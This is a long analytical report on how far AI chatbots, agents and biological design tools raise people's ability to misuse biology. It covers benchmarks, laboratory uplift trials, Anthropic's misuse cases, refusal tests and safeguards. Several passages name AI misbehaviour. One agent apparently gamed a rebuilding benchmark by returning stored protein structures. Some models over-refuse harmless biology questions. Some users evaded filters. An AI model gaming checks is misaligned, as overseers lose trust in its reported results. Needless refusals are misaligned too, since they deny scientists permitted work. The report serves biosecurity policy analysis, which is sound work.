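Multiplying the success rates assumes that the tasks are independent, so that success on one does not change the chance of success on another. This is probably false, because a model that misunderstands the protein will tend to fail both tasks that depend on understanding it. The failures would then fall in the same runs, and more of the other runs would succeed from start to finish. If every run that passed the hardest task also passed all the others, 30% of full runs would succeed. If the failures were instead spread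 across as many runs as possible, none would. The eight success rates alone are consistent with any figure from 0% to 30%.

Other features of the test affect the estimate in both directions. Cai and colleagues installed the tools in advance and, where a task needed them, supplied the correct answers to earlier steps, so one mistake could not spoil the rest of the job. A real user would have neither advantage, so both raise the 2.7% figure. But each model could submit only one answer per task, with nobody to point out mistakes, which lowers it. Requiring a perfect score is also a severe standard. By the same multiplication, the experts would complete the running and judging tasks together only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for Gemini.

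Ten attempts per task are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

A user could run the agent many times. At a 2.7% success rate per run, 25 full runs would give about an even chance of at least one success. But the user would then have to recognise the good result among about two dozen bad ones. An expert could often do this and a novice probably could not, so an agent this unreliable is much more useful to an expert.

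The estimate could also rise fast. If Gemini's success rate reached 90% on each of its four weak tasks, the product of its success rates would rise from 2.7% to 66%.

### Newer models

These results are already old. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025. SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, in describing ABLE, concluded that agents could use protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across many-step tasks. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise described agents in general as increasingly reliable but still prone to basic errors.

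Lee and colleagues tested seven models from February to April 2026 and published the results in June. They first asked the agents to choose tools, using 61 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. Many models scored around 80% on questions that described what a tool should do. Scores mostly fell to between 30% and 70% on questions that described a biological project that carried some risk. Refusals and content filters account for part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the second may simply have been harder.

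The agents then had to operate two tools, which meant navigating each tool's files and completing a simple exercise. Most could do it, though not every time. When they failed, they had usually taken a sensible approach but made a single mistake. Grok 4.3, for example, often gave up on one exercise when it found that its computer had no graphics chip, although its instructions had said that it did not need one. A person with no knowledge of biology could have corrected that in a sentence. Lee and colleagues think agents would probably succeed more often with a person watching, even one new to the tool, but they did not test this.

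The researchers tested whether biological knowledge helps the user instruct the agents. They wrote several versions of each prompt, adding biological detail to imitate users with increasing expertise. The extra detail did not reliably help, and in one of the harder exercises the agents did worse as it increased. For simple exercises, an expert may have less of an advantage over a novice than expected.

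The results for a harmless fluorescent protein suggest that expertise still matters for knowing which parts of a protein to preserve. The agents had to redesign the protein while keeping its function, which depends on certain positions in the sequence. They preserved nearly all of those positions when the prompt listed them, but often only some when it did not. A novice could therefore end up with a design that passes every simple check but does not glow. Lee and colleagues did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows which would have worked.

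Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones in the fluorescent protein exercise, a better result than in SecureBio's test. Lee and colleagues caution that the exercise was too easy to reveal a difference in design ability. Still, people can now download models that perform the basic operation of a biological design tool about as reliably as closed models from the same months.

A third test, from October 2026, covers still newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to propose small changes to proteins in 30 scenarios with potential for misuse. They scored most of the answers against laboratory measurements other researchers had already published, so nobody had to make the proteins. A score of zero means a model's proposals matched the average measured change, and a score of one means they were one standard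 deviation above it.

The models scored 0.359 overall without tools and 0.475 with six biological tools and up to four rounds of revision. The share of proposals in the top tenth of all measured changes rose only from 21.4% to 23.5%. Some of the gain may come from the extra rounds rather than the tools. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two by having models revise their answers without tools, but the results were too noisy to use.

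The gains also varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was weak without tools, gained 0.207, while Claude Opus 5 gained 0.004. Models that scored well without tools generally gained less from them (a correlation of −0.42). Part of that correlation is probably an artefact, because a model whose first score was low by chance would tend to score higher the second time even if the tools didn't help. In one scenario, a tool's scores strongly contradicted the laboratory results. Most models still improved, but a few relied on the wrong evidence and made their proposals worse. Non-experts who can choose a tool and run it correctly will therefore benefit little if they can't tell when its output is misleading.

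None of these three studies tested whether non-experts could use a biological design tool. Lee and colleagues consider a user with some background in the life sciences but no experience with the tools, which is far from a layperson, and they list human comparison groups as future work. Cai and colleagues likewise call for studies of people at several levels of training, with and without a language model.

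A good trial would give novices a harmless design task and let some use an agent and others only the tool's own web page. It would also run the agent alone. If novices with an agent did much better than novices with the web page, agents would be making biological design tools accessible. If the agent alone did as well as novices using it, the user's skill would no longer matter much, at least until someone had to physically make what was designed.

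### Agents that build new tools

Righetti and colleagues suggested in April 2026 that an agent may not need an existing BDT if it can build one. Six months later, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested this possibility. The researchers asked four language models, working as coding agents, to rebuild selected functions of three tools: a closed chemistry tool, a well-known protein-design tool from 2022 and a more complex one from 2025. Each agent had the training data, twelve hours on one graphics chip, no internet access, and either the full paper about the tool or only its abstract.

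All four agents matched the chemistry tool on the main measure, the share of proposed molecules that are chemically valid, although it is hard to score badly on that measure. On the 2022 protein tool, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score when it had the full paper, and the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 92%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also ran the original developers' code for the same twelve hours, and it reached 89%. They do not take a score above 100% to mean a better tool, because the agents were working towards that one measure.

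No agent clearly rebuilt the 2025 tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100%, but only by storing known protein structures and returning them. The tool's original code scored zero after twelve hours, so the agents may have lacked computing time as much as ability.

An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool. By contrast, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, an earlier project to retrain AlphaFold 2 from scratch. But the agents had help that a real builder might lack. The older tool's code or paper may have been in the language models' training data, and an automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild that tool. More importantly, the agents did not have to find or collect any data.

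Righetti and colleagues suspect that data limits new BDTs more than coding does. The study's results are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because every agent had the data it needed. They show that hiding a tool's methods gives little protection once the data is public. For the 2022 tool, agents averaged 84.5% of the original tool's score with the abstract alone, and only rose to 92.2% with the full paper.

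The Frontier Model Forum expects that non-experts might use agents to assemble or adapt tools for narrow tasks. The non-experts would first have to define the task and decide how to tell whether the new tool performs it. Researchers did both in the study. Judging whether a tool works can easily go wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol's stored structures, for example, someone who looked only at the score would have believed that they had a working design tool.

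For most purposes, this ability does little to make BDTs more accessible, because so many are already public. It matters more for private tools. A company that trained its model on public data could lose its lead to anyone with a good agent. The spread of BDTs would also become harder to track, because reviews such as the Global Risk Index find tools through published papers, and a person who builds one privately has no reason to publish.

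### Whether general models will replace BDTs

General models might also learn to design proteins and genomes so well that few people would use a separate biological design tool. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* treats this as an open question. Biological models differ from text models in their data, their design and how they improve with size, but nobody knows whether those differences will last. It accepts that separate work on the safety of biological models may add little if general models learn to reason about biological sequences as they do about text.

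Wang and colleagues' results without tools are some evidence that language models could replace the specialised tools. Given only a protein's sequence and a goal, the models put 21.4% of their proposals in the top tenth of measured changes, about twice what chance would give. The same paper cites work from September 2026 on designing proteins with language models alone.

But each proposal changed a single amino acid, which is about the simplest design problem there is. Most models also did better with access to tools, so BDTs were probably still useful. The strongest models gained little, possibly because they had already learned the information the tools provided. Wang and colleagues instead think that the quality of the tools' feedback limits performance, and that the strong models were already close to that limit.

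Teran describes a benchmarking study in which single-purpose tools outperformed general DNA models. The study compared one kind of biological design tool with another, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but it suggests that breadth alone is not enough for a model to outperform specialised tools.

General models may also keep using BDTs in the background, much as chatbots now use web search. Users would hardly notice whether a model designed a protein itself or called a BDT to do it. The difference would matter greatly to governments, because anyone can connect a public BDT to any agent, while the developer of a closed model controls any ability that exists only inside it.

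If general models did replace BDTs, new design abilities would spread the way chatbot abilities do, so governments would gain some months to assess each one before it appeared in a model anyone could download. Halstead's worry about many small research groups that nobody can regulate would become less pressing.

However, far more people would have access to such an ability. The only barriers would be the chatbot's safeguards and the users' own capacity to act on its answers.

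## Whether access on a computer becomes ability in a laboratory

Chatbots clearly help beginners answer difficult biology questions on a computer, but the evidence that they help in a laboratory is much weaker. The one large trial there found no significant benefit from the chatbots of mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. No published trial seems to have tested how much biological design tools (BDTs) help people with laboratory work.

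### What a plan leaves out

Suppose an AI agent has given the laboratory with the washing-powder enzyme a promising new sequence. That sequence is still only a string of letters. Somebody has to obtain the DNA, get bacteria to produce the protein, separate it from everything else in the cells and test whether it survives hot water. The bacteria may make hardly any of the protein, or it may clump, and both problems are hard to predict from the sequence.

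Scientists get past such problems largely through tacit knowledge, or skill that isn't written down. A chatbot could pass on the part that can be put into words, as Sandbrink expected. The rest is manual and visual skill, such as keeping a sample free of stray microbes or noticing that cells look unwell. A chatbot can describe these skills, but a description is a poor substitute for practice.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) separates gains in knowledge from "real uplift", an improvement in what an untrained person can do in a laboratory. Most published trials measure only gains in knowledge.

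### Answers on a screen

The usual indicator of expertise is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the source of the virology scores in the earlier comparison of open and closed models. Virologists averaged about 22% on it. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

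These scores show that models know a great deal about why experiments fail, but not that a model is two and a half times as good a virologist, since the people who scored 22% can run the experiments. Strict marking and a limit of 15 to 30 minutes a question also partly explain the low human score.

The VCT also no longer separates the newest models well. When Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful.

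A model's score also does not show whether a beginner can use the model's knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 novices and eight sets of computer tasks. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with chatbots and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task under one of the two conditions. The chatbots were the leading models of early and mid-2025.

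The odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, were 4.16 times as high for novices with chatbots as for those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The whole confidence interval lies well above 1, the value that would mean no effect, so chance is a poor explanation.

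On the VCT, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with chatbots, while experts scored 22%. The experts had no chatbots and probably less time, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices. In molecular biology, the experts scored higher than the novices, 33% to 25%.

The chatbots alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, about twice the score of the assisted novices. On a computer task, a model can do all the work and the person need only submit its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that participants' answers often contained text written by the model. This limits what the trial can show about ability in a laboratory, where a person has to carry out the work rather than submit an answer.

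Two other results suggest the same thing. On a long virology task, novices with chatbots scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone had been given the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the chatbots' advantage because finding the source was no longer the hard part. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. In addition, novices who used chatbots and said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time, and a confident mistake that matters little on a test could waste weeks in a laboratory.

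### 153 beginners at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

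Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless virus that cannot spread by itself. They received a goal for each task and a list of available materials, including some they did not need, but no instructions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

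Chatbots looked more useful for intermediate steps. In cell growing, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, though the researchers tested only for a benefit, which makes significance easier to reach. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet group completed the step.

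Because so few people had finished the core tasks, the team pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is sound.

That interval includes both no effect and more than a doubling, so the result doesn't establish that chatbots are useless to beginners in a laboratory or that they make beginners 42% more successful. It does make a tripling unlikely for people, tasks and chatbots like these, and it puts the odds of some benefit at about six to one. For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of people succeeded with the internet alone, that interval corresponds to about 5 to 16 successes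 per hundred people with a chatbot. The trial can't distinguish between those two rates, although someone deciding how strict a chatbot's safeguards should be would treat them very differently.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, about four times as many as took part. Recruiting on that scale is possible. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable teams of non-specialists, spread over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Keeping hundreds of beginners in a laboratory for two months would be much harder.

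The low success rates surprised almost everyone. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the chatbot group. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while people with a strong record in forecasting predicted 8% and 16%. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. If they are real, virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is to learn.

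The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found 25% success with chatbots and 5% without. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore roughly double their original estimate, so they evidently thought that an outbreak depends on much besides laboratory skill.

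### Unskilled hands or bad advice

If beginners failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, better chatbots would help them only a little. If they failed because the chatbots gave them wrong answers, the result could go out of date within a year.

More than half of the beginners managed to grow cells with only the internet, although biologists had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn it beside someone experienced. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, so people can apparently learn some seldom-written-down skills by watching. This supports Brent and McKelvey's complaint that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

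Many more people failed to assemble DNA, and chatbot errors were more often the cause. The task mostly required knowledge, since people had to analyse sequences and choose materials. The chatbots frequently got the sequences and materials wrong. People who used chatbots made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report on a closer analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations. They found that the chatbots had often given incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. For example, a newer model recommended the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them, while a model from mid-2025 got both wrong.

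This is a serious reason not to judge current chatbots by the trial. It is still not evidence that beginners would now succeed, because nobody tested the better advice in a laboratory. A person who has the right materials may still fail at the next step. The forecasters, who made their later predictions before this analysis appeared, expected only 7% of a chatbot group to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

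How people use chatbots is also an obstacle. Four in ten people in the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of a failing experiment. More practice may not have helped, since the people who used chatbots most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

The trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues is too small to settle any of this. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

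The paper reports that after a second attempt, four of five had succeeded with the chatbot and three of five without it, but its description of the second attempts adds up to only two without it. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which would have narrowed any real difference between the groups.

While preparing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. It repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-only o1 did not have that problem, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that because such studies will rarely be large enough for statistical significance, they should focus on how a chatbot helps or hinders at each step.

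Developers have started to test models on material closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI says that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers. GPT-6 Astra does better on the tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI also describes where models still fall short. These results are for agents alone, with no person at the bench.

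### People who already have training

Trained biologists are better able than beginners to question a chatbot and judge its answers, and many have a laboratory. Chan and colleagues add that experts may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 gave the earliest hint that experts might gain more. Access to the model raised the accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 points for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. That trial and RAND's exercise from the same period are now of historical interest, because the models they tested are several generations old.

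Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. In late 2025, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. Anthropic reported another trial in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Such experts averaged 64% of the available score with the model and 37% with the internet alone, a significant difference.

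A better plan may still fail. According to *Section 2*, an online digest of that system card, plans made with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, and no participant produced a complete protocol. The average was 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, so it did not fall steadily from one model to the next.

Anthropic relied more on experts' ratings when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Biologists gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Ratings like these can't replace a comparison group, because people often misjudge how well they would have done without help.

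Expertise affected how much the model helped people. In the exercise on protecting a crop, seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But when Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with its help, they found they needed their knowledge of the subject to ask questions that produced useful answers. Their plans had large gaps, and reviewers rated them only marginally feasible.

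The table compares the trials. All used models that their developers have since replaced, and only two involved physical work.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Work | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people in teams | Unnamed models of the GPT-4 period | Written plans | No significant difference | |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written answers | Small gains, not significant | |
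| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 beginners | o1 | Laboratory | 3 of 5 on first attempt | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Early to mid-2025 | Computer tasks | Over 17% correct | About 5% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Mid-2025 | Laboratory | 5.2% completed core tasks | 6.6% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Mythos Preview | Written plans | 0.64 of available score | 0.37 |

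These figures don't show whether novices or experts gain more, because the tasks and scales differ. The answer also depends on whether gains are measured as ratios or in percentage points. For example, in a project with ten steps that must all succeed, a beginner with a 50% chance at each step has about a 0.1% chance of finishing. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of finishing rises to about 3%, nearly thirty times higher. An expert who goes from 90% to 95% at each step goes from a 35% chance of finishing to 60%. The expert's chance less than doubles, but it rises by 25 percentage points, while the beginner's rises by fewer than three.

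Test scores tend to show beginners' gains, because beginners have so much room to improve. An expert's gain matters more to the danger any one person poses, but estimating the overall danger also requires knowing how many beginners and experts would attempt misuse.

A laboratory trial with trained biologists would help a great deal, but none appears to have been published. One of the senior scientists behind the trial of 153 beginners writes for METR that such trials are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research with dangerous potential needs closer oversight. The beginners' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out during it. The scientist proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, which could check whether the quicker tests still predict anything about real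 work.

### What biological design tools add at the bench

Nearly all the trials with people have studied chatbots. The tests of agents that operate BDTs, including ABLE, took place entirely on computers. Biologists have made and tested many AI-generated designs in laboratories, such as the bacteria-infecting viruses designed with Evo. But those experiments measured how often the designs worked and did not compare people who had the tool with similar people who lacked it.

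BDTs may help in a different way from chatbots. If one in a hundred candidate enzymes survives hot water, a laboratory may have to make about a hundred to find one that does. A better tool that raises the rate to one in ten would cut that to about ten, saving nine-tenths of the bench work without making any single step easier. That could be an enormous gain for a skilled team, but it would not help someone in the laboratory who can't make even one protein.

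That reasoning fits the usual view that BDTs help experts, which no trial has confirmed. But a tool that also proposed designs that were easier to produce might help people with modest skills as well. The harmless design trial suggested earlier for agents could test this if it also included trained biologists and people without any BDT, and if participants had to make their proteins and show that they worked.

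### The scientists in Anthropic's files

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on a mosquito-borne virus, for work planned at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models confined that work to two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the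 help was mostly clerical.

The third user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on viruses from the smallpox family in about an hour. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. In one, a specialist researcher used Claude, a general chatbot, to assemble a collection of venom molecules and then to build a system that generates improved ones, in effect a biological design tool. The stated aims included painkillers and antidepressants.

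In those two cases the filters let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended. The company had designed them to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential away from novices, but these users were specialists doing new research that could lead to medicines or poisons.

The five cases show that trained people with laboratory access value frontier chatbots enough to get around a company's restrictions. A novice with the same answers would still have needed a laboratory and years of practice. Claude helped with reading, planning, data analysis and writing, which suggests that it saves time on tasks that take up much of a scientist's week, even when the experiments themselves are slow.

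The cases provide much less evidence of how far Claude advanced the work. Anthropic had no comparison group of similar scientists working without the model, and a grant application drafted in an hour may never receive funding. The company says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude.

The five cases also cannot show that scientists gain more than novices do. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and describes them as atypical. A novice who asks openly about a known weapon will probably be refused at once, which leaves an investigator little to write about. Scientists also make up a large share of the people who ask advanced questions about biology, so they would dominate such a collection even if everyone gained equally. In 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts,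 most of them ordinary civilian science.

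## How far safeguards and access controls slow each route

Safeguards can slow the chatbot route as long as the most capable chatbots run only on their developers' computers. They slow the design-tool route much less, because few biological design tools (BDTs) have safeguards and people who download a tool can often remove them. DNA order screening applies to both routes, but the United States does not yet require it for everyone.

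### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A hosted chatbot runs on the company's computers, so the company can intervene at several points. A filter can check the question, the model can decline to answer, and another filter can check the answer before the user sees it. Staff can look for patterns across conversations and close accounts. If a safeguard proves too weak, the company can replace it for all users at once or withdraw the model.

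A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer's filters no longer apply. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but Gopal and colleagues showed in 2023 how cheaply other people could undo that training.

Carter and Butchello (2026) write in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, that once a biological design tool's code, data and weights are all public, some version of it will probably always be available.

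A company has no more control over an open-weight chatbot it has released than a university has over a protein model it has published. Even simple monitoring, such as flagging users who send unusually many queries, may help on a hosted biological design tool (BDT), as it may on a hosted chatbot. The leading chatbots are mostly hosted, while many BDTs are public, so developers have far more opportunity to apply safeguards on the chatbot route.

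A developer can also lose control of a closed model if someone steals the weights. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to tighten security around the weights. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

### Which models have safeguards

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models and 1.4% of the other models, or about 21 language models and 17 biological models. The two groups use different safeguards. About 20 of the 21 language models filter questions or answers during use, and 13 restrict who has access. Only one of the biological models uses such a filter. Eleven of the 17 had further training to make them safer, and the developers of six left dangerous sequences out of the training data.

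The difference makes sense because a filter is of little use on a tool that people run themselves. Developers of biological design tools mostly choose safeguards built into the model, which remain when someone downloads it, but further training can weaken them.

The gap between 95% and 1.4% makes BDT developers look more careless than they are, because most of their tools need no safeguards. About half of the leading tools in the Global Risk Index needed no immediate action, and the proportion is probably higher among little-known ones. The share of the most dangerous tools that have safeguards would be a more useful figure, but outsiders can't easily work it out because Epoch AI removed the safeguard details from its public database and gives them only to people with a legitimate interest.

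### BioTIER's test of 52 language models

A documented safeguard may still work badly. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested how well language models separate dangerous biology from the harmless kind. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions:

- 249 ask for information that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse to give the public.
- 149 concern research with both good and harmful uses, which models should discuss only with verified researchers.
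- 144 are harmless, though some touch on risky subjects in a general way.

An ordinary user should therefore be refused on the first 398 questions and get answers to the other 144. The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times. When a filter didn't block the reply, three other language models judged whether it contained what was asked for.

The models' refusal rates on the 398 questions ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Among the open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate, at 47.1%. The researchers tested four of the closed models again in July 2026, and the table includes all four.

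| Model | Refused when it should, first test | Same, July 2026 | Harmless questions answered, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not repeated | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86% to 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95% to 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | About 98% or more |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 47.1% | Not repeated | About 98% or more |

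Three of the four models changed considerably within weeks. Gemini's refusals rose by 28 percentage points after Google added service-level refusals outside the model. Only a host can make this kind of correction, but a host can also loosen its safeguards without telling anyone, and GPT-5.5 and Grok became more permissive over the same period. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b behaves the same way until its user alters it, so the 47.1% figure applies only to unaltered copies.

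Marshall and colleagues measured whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or useful. Many of the most permissive models were older or smaller, and some of their answers may have been worthless. Marshall and colleagues also used single questions in English and did not try to trick the models. The 96.4% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore applies only to plain requests, and a determined person might get further.

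Some of the remaining failures may be easy to fix. One theme, which the researchers do not name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous questions that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that strict closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are free. This is true of anything open models already do well, but less so of the newest abilities, which only closed models have until open ones catch up some months later.

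### The cost of refusing too much

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of the 144 harmless questions, almost a quarter, whereas most models answered more than 98% of them. The unnecessary refusals mostly involved subjects close to the dangerous ones, so a virologist, or a teacher explaining how a past epidemic spread, might run into them often, while a plant breeder would probably seldom notice them. Nobody has measured how much these refusals hinder research, and Marshall and colleagues leave the question for later work.

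Even a very accurate filter would turn away many more honest people than dangerous ones, because nearly everyone who asks about biology is honest. Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 96% of the dangerous questions and wrongly refuses 1% of the others will stop 96 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company might accept that many wrong refusals to prevent a catastrophe. But cutting the wrong refusal rate to 0.1% would be much better if the filter still caught as many dangerous questions, because biologists would face about 9,000 fewer refusals.

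Gemini's refusals of dangerous questions rose by 28 points, while its answers to harmless ones changed by no more than about two. This suggests that developers can make a chatbot refuse more dangerous questions with little effect on harmless ones. Overly strict safeguards may also reduce security, since frustrated researchers can move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards and less monitoring.

Another remedy is to give verified scientists answers that the public cannot have, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for the 149 questions about dual-use research. They acknowledge that people may share or fake credentials, that some institutions supervise research less closely than others, and that intentions are harder to check than identity. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, so some might well have passed a check of their identity and profession.

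### Anthropic's pause

A company that does not trust its filters can also hold a model back. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use. The pause is a separate decision from the six-week delay in training.

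*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Amodei thinks halting all AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the field must slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

The pause keeps the abilities of Anthropic's next models away from the general public for now. It doesn't withdraw the models people already use or bind other companies. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, the pause will have done little to prevent misuse. Amodei hopes competitors will adopt similar safeguards instead. He writes that responsible practices tend to spread because they attract recruits and customers, and he also wants legislation to set the pace for the whole industry.

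A university group could hold back a biological design tool in the same way, but it would usually have less reason to. Anthropic can use the time to improve filters it will still control after release, while a group that plans to publish the tool's weights has no such filters.

### Leaving pathogen data out of training

The developers of a BDT can instead try to keep it from learning anything dangerous by leaving hazardous sequences out of its training data. A BDT learns patterns from the sequences it is trained on, so it should be poor at predicting or designing things that were left out.

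Evo 2, a large DNA model, is the best-known example of filtering training data. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did poorly at predictions about viruses that infect humans. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of the training data for the version they published, and it became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. Later training can partly undo this kind of filtering.

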